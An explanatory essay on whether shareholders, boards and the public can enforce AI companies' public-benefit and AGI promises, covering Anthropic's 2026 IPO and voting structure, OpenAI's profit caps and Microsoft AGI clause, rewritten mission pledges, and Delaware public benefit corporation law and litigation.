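# Can shareholders, boards and the public hold AI companies to their public-benefit and AGI promises?

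## What was promised, and who could hold a company to it

Several companies that build artificial intelligence have promised to do it for everyone's benefit. Some of these promises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though companies and contracts define it differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have written a public purpose into their charters, the documents that legally create a company. That does not settle whether anyone could make them keep to it, a question that became a practical one for thousands of new shareholders in November 2026.

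On 19 November Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq, a US stock exchange. The company's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But even if the new shareholders all voted together, they could not outvote Anthropic's seven founders, who keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus the company filed in October. A new shareholder who came to believe that Anthropic was developing AI irresponsibly could sell her shares or cast a losing vote against management. Whether she could do anything more depends on what the charter's promise means in law, what she can find out, and who else has power over the board.

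A serious reason to limit shareholders in this way is that most people buy shares to make money, and shareholders with enough votes to make Anthropic keep its promise could also make it break that promise. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* described the arrangement as insulating the company from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it considers best for humanity. The drawback is that if the founders stray from that purpose, the other owners cannot use their votes to bring them back to it. Much of the disagreement about how to govern AI companies depends on which of these two dangers people fear more.

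### Three meanings of "public"

The word "public" has three meanings in this debate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". She meant a listed company, whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. People who want AI "in public hands" usually mean a state-owned company, owned wholly or mainly by a government. In "public benefit corporation" (PBC), the legal form that both Anthropic and OpenAI have taken, "public" describes the company's purpose, not who owns it. Directors of a PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter.

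A company can be public in any one of these senses without the others. The oil company Saudi Aramco is listed in Riyadh and belongs mostly to the Saudi state. The insurer Lemonade and the glasses retailer Warby Parker are listed PBCs. OpenAI is a PBC that is neither listed nor state-owned. Google's parent, Alphabet, is public only in that its shares are listed.

Going public put Anthropic's shares on a stock exchange, but that does not by itself make the company answerable to citizens. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or roughly 6% of the company at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that no more than 20% of the offering was set aside for retail investors (individuals buying for themselves), so individuals got a little over 1% of the company at most. They may have bought more on the market since,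 but that would not change much, because Anthropic's prospectus warns buyers that they cannot swing a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*).

A PBC has to serve the public, but its legal form doesn't let the public enforce that duty. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the board for neglecting the company's public benefit, as CNA (2026) explains in a guide to the form. Someone who loses a job to an AI system, or whose data an AI system leaks, has no such claim unless they also own enough of the company's stock.

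A stock market listing does not legally turn a mission-driven company into a profit-maximizing one, though critics of stock markets say it does. Anthropic's directors had the same balancing duty on 20 November, after the listing, as on 18 November. A listing may well change the pressure on them, through a daily share price and investors who compare quarterly results, but that is a claim about behavior and needs evidence. A state-owned company need not benefit humanity, or even the country's own citizens, because the government can run it for tax revenue or military advantage.

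### A four-part test

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, a board of directors or a newspaper's readers. Accountability in this sense differs from good conduct, since a company could keep every promise even if no one had the power to make it do so.

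Under a test drawn from Bovens's account, someone can hold a company to a promise if there is a standard to judge by, information about the company's conduct, someone entitled to act, and a consequence. Bovens leaves the standard mostly implicit in the idea of passing judgment. It should be a separate condition for AI companies because their promises are often so broad that two honest judges could disagree about whether the same conduct kept them.

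Creditors can easily hold a company to an ordinary debt. Meta sold $15 billion of bonds at the start of November to pay for its AI expansion, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. The bonds specify how much Meta must pay and when, and every bondholder can see whether the money has arrived. If it hasn't, Meta is in default and the bondholders can go to court.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in a message that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times reproduced the message in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

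This promise is a weak standard because it depends on confidence, apparently Anthropic's own. If the company released a model quickly and said it was confident, it would have kept the promise as worded. It would be far easier to judge a pledge to release no model until a named outside laboratory had passed it.

Outsiders have better information than before, because a listed company must publish regular reports. But these reports are mainly for investors, and CNA points out that the law does not require an independent audit of whether a PBC is living up to its mission. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, says it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little. She was discussing OpenAI, which is unlisted, so her point applies somewhat less to Anthropic.

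If the new shareholders thought Amodei had broken his word, they would lack the votes to act. The most plausible candidate to do so is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. But it is unclear how much control the board has over whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for such a decision to go to the board.

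The pledge itself carries no penalty, and the company's share price might even rise after a breach, since releasing a model early can bring in revenue early. The trustees could replace directors, and those directors could replace Amodei. Amodei may well be sincere, but his pledge sets a vague standard, the information for checking it is patchy, and only the trustees have real power to act. Any consequence depends entirely on whether they choose to do so.

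### The company law behind the promises

Organizers form a US company by filing a charter with a state. The charter states the company's purpose and the rights its shares carry. Changing it normally takes a board decision and a shareholder vote, so a purpose written there is harder to drop than one on a website.

A company's shares usually carry a claim on its profits and a vote. Shareholders elect directors rather than running the business themselves. The directors, who sit together as the board, appoint the chief executive and make or approve the largest decisions. A company's charter can create several classes of shares with different rights. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and put only one on sale. Supervoting shares carry more votes than their economic stake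 would give them, and founders use them to raise money without giving up control.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who made a decision on good information, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. If an AI company's board commissioned a proper safety review, read it and then honestly approved a risky release, a court would probably find that the board had done its duty, even if the release was unwise.

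When directors breach their duty, the injured party is usually the company, but the directors decide whether the company sues. A shareholder can get around this by bringing a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company. Before suing, the shareholder generally has to ask the board to bring the case or persuade the court that asking would be pointless.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States, the company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and publish a prospectus describing its business, risks and governance. Because of this requirement, outsiders can now read much more about how power works inside Anthropic. The prospectus carries a notice on its cover that the SEC does not vouch for its contents.

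The law of the state where a company filed its charter governs relations between its directors and shareholders, wherever its staff work. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco but chartered in Delaware. Most large listed US companies are also chartered there, which gives Delaware's judges unusual influence over American business. Delaware corporate law develops mainly through their rulings. There are decades of rulings on ordinary corporations, but CNA counts very few on PBCs, a form that Delaware created only in 2013, so there is little precedent for predicting how a court would treat a broken AI promise. Companies can also choose another state. Microsoft is chartered in Washington State, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it as a Texas corporation.

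### Where the companies stand

The position of six leading AI developers in December 2026 was as follows.

| Company | Legal form | Listed? | Stated mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC whose directors the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints | No; expects to list in 2027 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects most of the board | Yes, since November 2026 | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity |
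| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Yes, since 2004 (as Google) | Organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful (Google's mission) |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Yes, since 1986 | Empower every person and organization on the planet to achieve more |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Yes, since 2012 (as Facebook) | Build the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible |
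| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 | Understand the true nature of the universe (xAI's own mission) |

Only OpenAI's mission mentions AGI, and only the two PBCs have charters that commit them to a public benefit. An ordinary corporation's charter typically allows any lawful business. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, also says it builds AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but a shareholder who thought it had stopped doing so would struggle to find a charter clause to rely on.

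Two of the six went public in 2026. SpaceX bought xAI in February and raised $75 billion in its June offering, then a record. Elon Musk kept 85.1% of the votes, according to the prospectus, as reported in The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. Anthropic then broke the record by raising $81.3 billion. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the offering had also exercised in full their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brings the total to about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

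OpenAI has delayed its public offering. It filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June, so the SEC can read it but the public cannot yet. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was prioritizing safety. When an interviewer asked in early November whether OpenAI would be ready in 2027, its president, Greg Brockman, answered "I think so," The Standard reported.

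Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, were less sure. In late November they put the chance of OpenAI officially announcing an offering by June 2027 at about 28%, down from more than 50% at the start of the month. They put the chance of an announcement by October 2027 at 50%. Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026) linked the fall to Anthropic's shares, which had just closed below their offer price. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) says those shares had recovered to 45% above the offer price by early December, so the odds may have moved again. The same article gave a different reason for doubt, reporting that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target.

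In a memo to staff that same week, described in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026), Brockman called top-line revenue the company's most important business metric and told employees to prepare for the scrutiny that a listed company faces. He also told them to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". He wrote that OpenAI would sometimes "build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before offering it to everyone, and that the income would help make such capabilities cheaper and more widely available. A critic could call this a departure from the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity, while Brockman presents it as the way to fund that promise. The charter purpose is worded broadly enough for either reading.

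## When a promise is definite and lasting enough to enforce

An AI company can make the same promise in several legal forms, and the form largely determines who can object if the company breaks it. The promise must also be clear enough for outsiders to recognize a breach, and it must last, because a company that can withdraw a promise on its own can do so just when keeping it becomes expensive. Here are five forms, ranked by legal force.

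| Form | Example | Could an outsider recognize a breach? | Can the company withdraw it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | Anthropic's public-benefit purpose | Only in extreme cases, because the wording is broad | No, it needs a shareholder vote |
| Contract | OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft | Often, if the terms are public | No, but the parties can change it together |
| Agreement with a state official | The 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general | Often, where the terms are specific | No, the official has to agree |
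| Published policy | The OpenAI Charter | Sometimes | Yes |
| Slogan | Google DeepMind's "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Hardly ever | Yes |

A charter clause ranks first because the rest of the company's conduct has to fit within it and management can't remove it without a shareholder vote. That vote offers less protection where insiders hold most of the votes, as at Anthropic. A contract can be easier to enforce than a charter clause, since it usually names a sum or a date, but normally only the parties can sue over it. An agreement with a state official involves someone whose job is to represent the public. Management can rewrite a published policy whenever it likes, but a company that advertises one policy and follows another may face penalties under laws against false safety statements.

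The wording of a promise is a poor guide to its legal status. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds them remarkably similar, even though Anthropic's is a charter clause and Google DeepMind's is a slogan.

Even a large donor may have little to rely on if no one wrote the promise into a contract. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and later sued it for becoming a for-profit business. He acknowledged in court that no contract set the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He had relied on the nonprofit's charter and his understanding of its mission. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise, because it found Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. Such deadlines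 are awkward for promises about a mission, because a company can drift from its mission in small steps over a decade, leaving critics no obvious day on which to sue.

### What "benefits all of humanity" rules out

OpenAI's promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity could mean that every person ends up better off, in which case a release that puts one translator out of work breaks it. It could instead mean that the gains to some people outweigh the losses to others, and then a company could defend almost any release by pointing to large enough gains. The promise also doesn't specify whether to compare the outcome with a world without AGI or with one in which a less careful rival built it first.

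Suppose a company finishes a model that helps biologists find new drugs much faster, and testers discover that it also helps people with modest training plan an attack with an engineered virus. AI companies expect to face such choices. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that the prospectus mentions both cures for major diseases and new bioweapons. Nearly a third of the filing covers risks, some of them "catastrophic or existential", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

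Suppose releasing an AI model would save 100,000 lives a year but add a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills 20 million people. That risk amounts to 20,000 expected deaths a year, so release would save lives on balance. If the added chance is one in a hundred, the expected deaths rise to 200,000 a year and the company should hold the model back. Probably no one can estimate such a chance well enough to tell these two cases apart, so two honest boards could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

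Both boards could quote the mission in their defense. The board that released the model would point to the patients, and the board that refused would point to the people an attack might kill. OpenAI's more detailed principles don't settle the matter either. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised users "very broad latitude" and also promised "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty". He added that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some user empowerment for more resilience against risks. This describes the problem fairly, but it gives outsiders no standard for checking the company's answer.

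The extra word "responsibly" in Anthropic's charter helps a little, because an outsider could ask whether Anthropic tested the model and weighed the results before deciding whether to release it. But a company that had done both would meet this standard whatever it decided.

The words still exclude some outcomes. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's 2020 remark that a successful OpenAI could perhaps "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that people could ever reach, and that one group of investors should not have it. If OpenAI built AGI and gave all the proceeds to its investors, no one could seriously argue that it had kept its promise. Most real decisions are far less extreme, so a promise must be more specific to constrain them. OpenAI made several more specific promises about AGI.

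### The undertaking to help a rival

In April 2018, OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its legal charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

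This promise is much more definite than the mission, since it describes both an event and what OpenAI would do about it. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether the rival shared its values and took safety seriously, and whether the odds had passed 50%. It also left the details to "case-by-case agreements". If an outsider argued today that Anthropic met the description, OpenAI could reply that it put Anthropic's odds at 40%, and no one could prove that estimate wrong.

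For some years, signed agreements backed the OpenAI Charter. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, all investors and employees agreed in writing that its obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI (2019) added that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors received nothing. These agreements made it harder for investors to complain if OpenAI stepped aside for a rival, but gave the public no right to complain if OpenAI refused to do so.

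Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no such promise. In the closest passage, he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the new principles to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the full OpenAI Charter was still on the company's website on 24 June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

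Euronews cited a blog post by Altman as a clue to OpenAI's thinking. In it, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and he proposed sharing the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. Helping one front-runner finish first fits badly with that view.

### The caps on investors' profits

A limit on profits should be easier to check. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap reduced its incentive to chase unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

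OpenAI negotiated the profit caps separately with each investor, so they were hard for outsiders to follow. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collected what was public, including Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was in "single digits now". Clearer figures came out at Musk's trial. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, roughly seven times the approximately $13 billion invested.

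That target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft reached it, according to California Insider. If OpenAI paid nothing in the meantime, $92 billion would grow to about $190 billion in four years and $570 billion in ten, even before inflation. The cap would never limit anyone's profit if it grew faster than OpenAI could pay it off.

Investors then put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a structure without caps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. OpenAI announced the change in May 2025, saying the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. Altman also argued that demand for AI was much higher than expected and that the new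 structure would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

In the restructuring that followed, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new company. Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays its owners. Let C be the sum of everyone's caps and V the total that OpenAI ever pays out. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was less than C. With its stake, it receives 0.26V, which is more than it would have received under the caps if V is less than about 1.35 times C, and less if V is higher.

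If the caps added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old structure and would receive $2.6 trillion under the new one. These sums ignore any later dilution of the nonprofit's stake and a warrant that would give it more shares if the company's value rose enough. The new structure gives the nonprofit a surer income if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but the nonprofit loses the most if AGI produces enormous wealth, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the caps for.

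The investors who had signed the agreements capping their returns stood to gain from ending them. The public was not a party to those agreements, so only the nonprofit's board or state officials could object on its behalf. California's attorney general accepted the new structure on the conditions in the 2025 memorandum.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to it. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this arrangement through the companies' announcements up to April 2026.

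The 2019 contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the OpenAI Charter. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the public could read it only after it became an exhibit at Musk's trial. By then the companies had reportedly added a financial test in a 2023 agreement. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

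A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", though people could still argue over how much a system could generate. The larger problem is that the financial test changed what the clause protected. As first written, the clause would end Microsoft's rights once AI became capable enough, however little Microsoft had earned. Under the financial test, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay the early investors in full.

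Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025). The two companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first (OpenAI, 2025).

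The panel was an improvement because it gave the decision to people outside OpenAI. But the decision now mattered much less, because the same agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. The clause had once excluded AGI from Microsoft's commercial license.

The panel's role did not last long. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged, but two months later they amended the contract. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's license through 2032 is no longer exclusive. Microsoft (2026) gave simplicity, flexibility and certainty as the reasons and did not mention AGI. OpenAI published the same terms. Willison concluded that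 the AGI clause was dead, which is the natural reading, although the companies did not explain what happened to the research rights.

The companies could drop the clause only if both agreed, and both preferred predictable payments to an argument about what counts as AGI. Anyone who had seen the clause as a protection for humanity had no say in the decision.

### Promises the companies rewrote

US charities describe their mission in an annual form that the tax authority makes public. In its 2022 form, OpenAI's nonprofit said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 form, which came out in November 2025, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, described this change as the last in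 a long series. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, joked that OpenAI could finally start focusing on financial returns.

A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in Business Standard, argued that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. He warned that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. This concern has some merit, but OpenAI had already used the wording that omits safety in its 2018 Charter and its 2019 announcement of the for-profit arm. Its website still lists safety among the things the mission requires.

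Restoring "safely" would not settle the case of the drug-finding model, but it would make withholding the model easier to defend than releasing it. Losing the phrase about financial return may matter more, because an outsider could have compared that phrase with how OpenAI was raising money.

Anthropic had made a more definite promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how dangerous its models become. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards.

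Google's abandoned promise was even clearer. In 2018 it published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. A single weapons contract would have shown a breach. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

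Lévesque argues that these companies all put financial interest ahead of mission when the two conflict. OpenAI's removal of its profit caps fits her claim well. The evidence from Anthropic and Google is more mixed, because a company may want to stay ahead of its rivals for revenue, safety or national security, and outsiders can't easily tell which. OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026, reportedly to prioritize safety, counts somewhat against her claim. Still, Anthropic and Google both gave themselves more freedom, and neither needed an outsider's permission.

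### When a company may fairly change its mind

The companies can reply that fixed promises become outdated when technology changes this fast. Altman's example is GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI worried about releasing its weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and he now calls that worry misplaced. If OpenAI had promised never to release a model that capable, it would have had to break its word or keep a pointless rule. He wants OpenAI to update its positions as it learns, and promises that it will be "transparent about when, how, and why" its principles change.

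This is a good defense of changing promises about methods. A safety test written in 2023 may miss dangers that models pose in 2026, and a company that promised to run it should replace it with a better one. The same goes for technical thresholds, and for definitions of AGI that turn out to measure the wrong thing.

The defense is much weaker for a promise about how a company will behave under a pressure it foresaw. OpenAI promised to assist a rival because it feared a race. It later cited the existence of "many great AGI companies" as a reason to drop its profit caps, but that is what one would expect to see in such a race. Google dropped its weapons pledge because of a change in world politics, and nothing about the technology had made the pledge obsolete.

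Anthropic has a better case, since it argues that pausing alone would defeat the pledge's purpose. But it could have foreseen that rivals might not pause, and could have said from the start that it would pause only if they did.

A company can also allow for change without keeping the whole decision to itself. For example, it could promise to replace a safety test only with one that an outside laboratory considers at least as strict. It could then update its tests as it learned more, but not relax them just because a rival was about to release a model first.

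## What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic could change its safety policy on its own, but not the public purpose in its charter. How far that purpose binds its directors depends on sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's General Corporation Law (*Public Benefit Corporations*), which also govern OpenAI's operating company. Ordinary corporate law applies where those sections contain no special rule.

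### The duty to balance

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. It sets no minimum size for the benefit and no standard for how precisely it must be worded, so a company could name the health of everyone on Earth or the survival of one town's orchestra. Anthropic's "long-term benefit of humanity" apparently qualifies. A promise to publish the results of every dangerous-capability test would also qualify, and outsiders could check it far more easily.

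Directors must then balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Releasing the drug-finding model that could also help someone plan an attack would earn money for shareholders and help patients, but it would endanger many others. The statute doesn't rank these interests or set a minimum for any of them. Directors could release the model, withhold it or sell it only to vetted laboratories, and describe any of these choices as a balance. OpenAI's charter is stricter on this point. CNA notes that it requires directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

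Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must pursue the company's long-term value to its shareholders and may look after other people only as a means to that end, according to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). They could withhold the drug-finding model, but they would have to argue that a disaster would eventually cost shareholders more than the lost sales. PBC directors could withhold it solely because it was too dangerous to people outside the company.

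The statute gives directors strong protection when they carry out the balancing duty. They meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision that most sensible people would reject can therefore still meet the duty. Greco and Guarnera, who practice at a Delaware corporate law firm, describe this as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

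Owning a lot of stock doesn't by itself give a director a legal conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board and holds about 241 million shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a hasty release raised the share price by 10%, she would be about $2 billion richer on paper, but her shareholding alone wouldn't give her a conflict. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it.

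At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of its success. The board therefore assesses the company against standards the board itself chose. If Anthropic's board measured responsibility by the number of safety papers its staff published, it could report a rising count as success even in a year when one of the company's models caused serious harm.

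No outside auditor has to check the statement. A company's charter or bylaws may require third-party certification, yearly statements or making the statements public, but the law does not require any of these. Some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental practices.

### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. In an unlisted PBC, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, individually or together. In a listed PBC, they need the lesser of 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million on the day they sue. The dollar figure is therefore the lower threshold at any listed PBC worth more than $100 million.

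At Anthropic the difference is very large, though its exact size depends on how one values the company. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the $1.5 trillion valuation is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares people could still acquire through options and similar rights. The statute counts only outstanding shares. On that basis the company was worth about $1.3 trillion when its first day of trading closed at $97.17 a share, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. At the $83 offer price, the same shares were worth about $1.1 trillion.

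| Basis | Value of Anthropic | 2% of it | Compared with $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, fully diluted | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | 15,000 times |
| Offer price, outstanding shares | About $1.1 trillion | About $22 billion | About 11,000 times |
| First-day close, outstanding shares | About $1.3 trillion | About $26 billion | About 13,000 times |

Listing therefore lowered the threshold by a factor of 11,000 to 13,000, rather than the 15,000 implied by the headline valuation. At the offer price, a plaintiff would need about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily hold that many, and 241 people with 100 shares each could reach the threshold together. If the 2% test still applied, even Dario Amodei could not sue alone, because his 245 million shares are about 1.8% of those outstanding.

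The 2% test still applies to OpenAI. The Paypers reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would put the threshold at about $25 billion. An OpenAI employee with $1 billion of stock who thought the board was neglecting the mission would have to find other shareholders with about $24 billion of stock to reach it.

Plaintiffs must meet the threshold in any lawsuit to enforce the balancing duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) headed the section containing the threshold "Derivative suits", but the present version covers any action to enforce that duty. In a derivative suit, plaintiffs must also meet the usual conditions, including having owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision. Someone who bought Anthropic stock after a reckless release could not bring a derivative suit over that release. Suits over misleading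 statements to investors fall under other laws with different requirements.

### Why such a suit is hard to win

A low threshold for suing does little for shareholders if they then lose. The best evidence so far of how they fare in court comes from MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. At the start of 2025 it was short of cash, and its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of January. Tilden Park and King Street, two lenders that already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million in return for the right to convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares, at a final price of $2.25 each. The company's last funding round, in 2021, had valued its shares at $15.50. The deal would give the two lenders nearly 85% of the company.

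According to the complaint in a later lawsuit, shareholders with more than half of the stock objected to the deal and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved it without a vote. Holders of nearly 30% of the stock, about fifteen times the stake required to sue, then filed the lawsuit. Nathan Cook, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, dismissed the case before trial in July 2026.

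In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) held that the statute protected the committee. The shareholders conceded that its members were disinterested and that they had no facts to show gross negligence. They complained that the committee's adviser had not searched hard enough for a better offer, but this concerned only the shareholders' money. They later argued that the committee had not balanced anything, but by then it was too late to add to their complaint. They also had no facts to support this argument because they had not used their right to inspect the company's records before suing.

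The shareholders would also have lost if they had argued only that the deal was foolish. Cook linked the phrase about "ordinary, sound judgment" to the law on corporate waste, which applies only when a company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up. A reckless AI release would rarely count as waste, because it would normally bring in revenue.

Shareholders who believed that an AI company had neglected its mission could learn from these mistakes by first inspecting the records for evidence that the directors never considered the danger. But Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. A board that followed this advice would have those minutes whether it had considered the danger carefully or only briefly before approving the release.

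It is also unclear how uninformed a plaintiff must show the directors were. Cook wrote that the plaintiffs had to plead facts suggesting that directors had failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". Read strictly, that could mean all three, which would protect directors who had studied only the expected revenue. A later court would probably reject that reading because it would remove most of the duty to consider anyone other than shareholders.

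### What a court could order

Even if shareholders proved that Anthropic's directors had approved a release without looking at the safety tests, the directors would be unlikely to pay damages. Delaware companies can include a charter clause that shields directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and MPower had one. The PBC statute extends this shield by providing that, unless directors had a conflict of interest, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of such a clause. A company that wanted to make its directors more careful could opt out of this rule in its charter.

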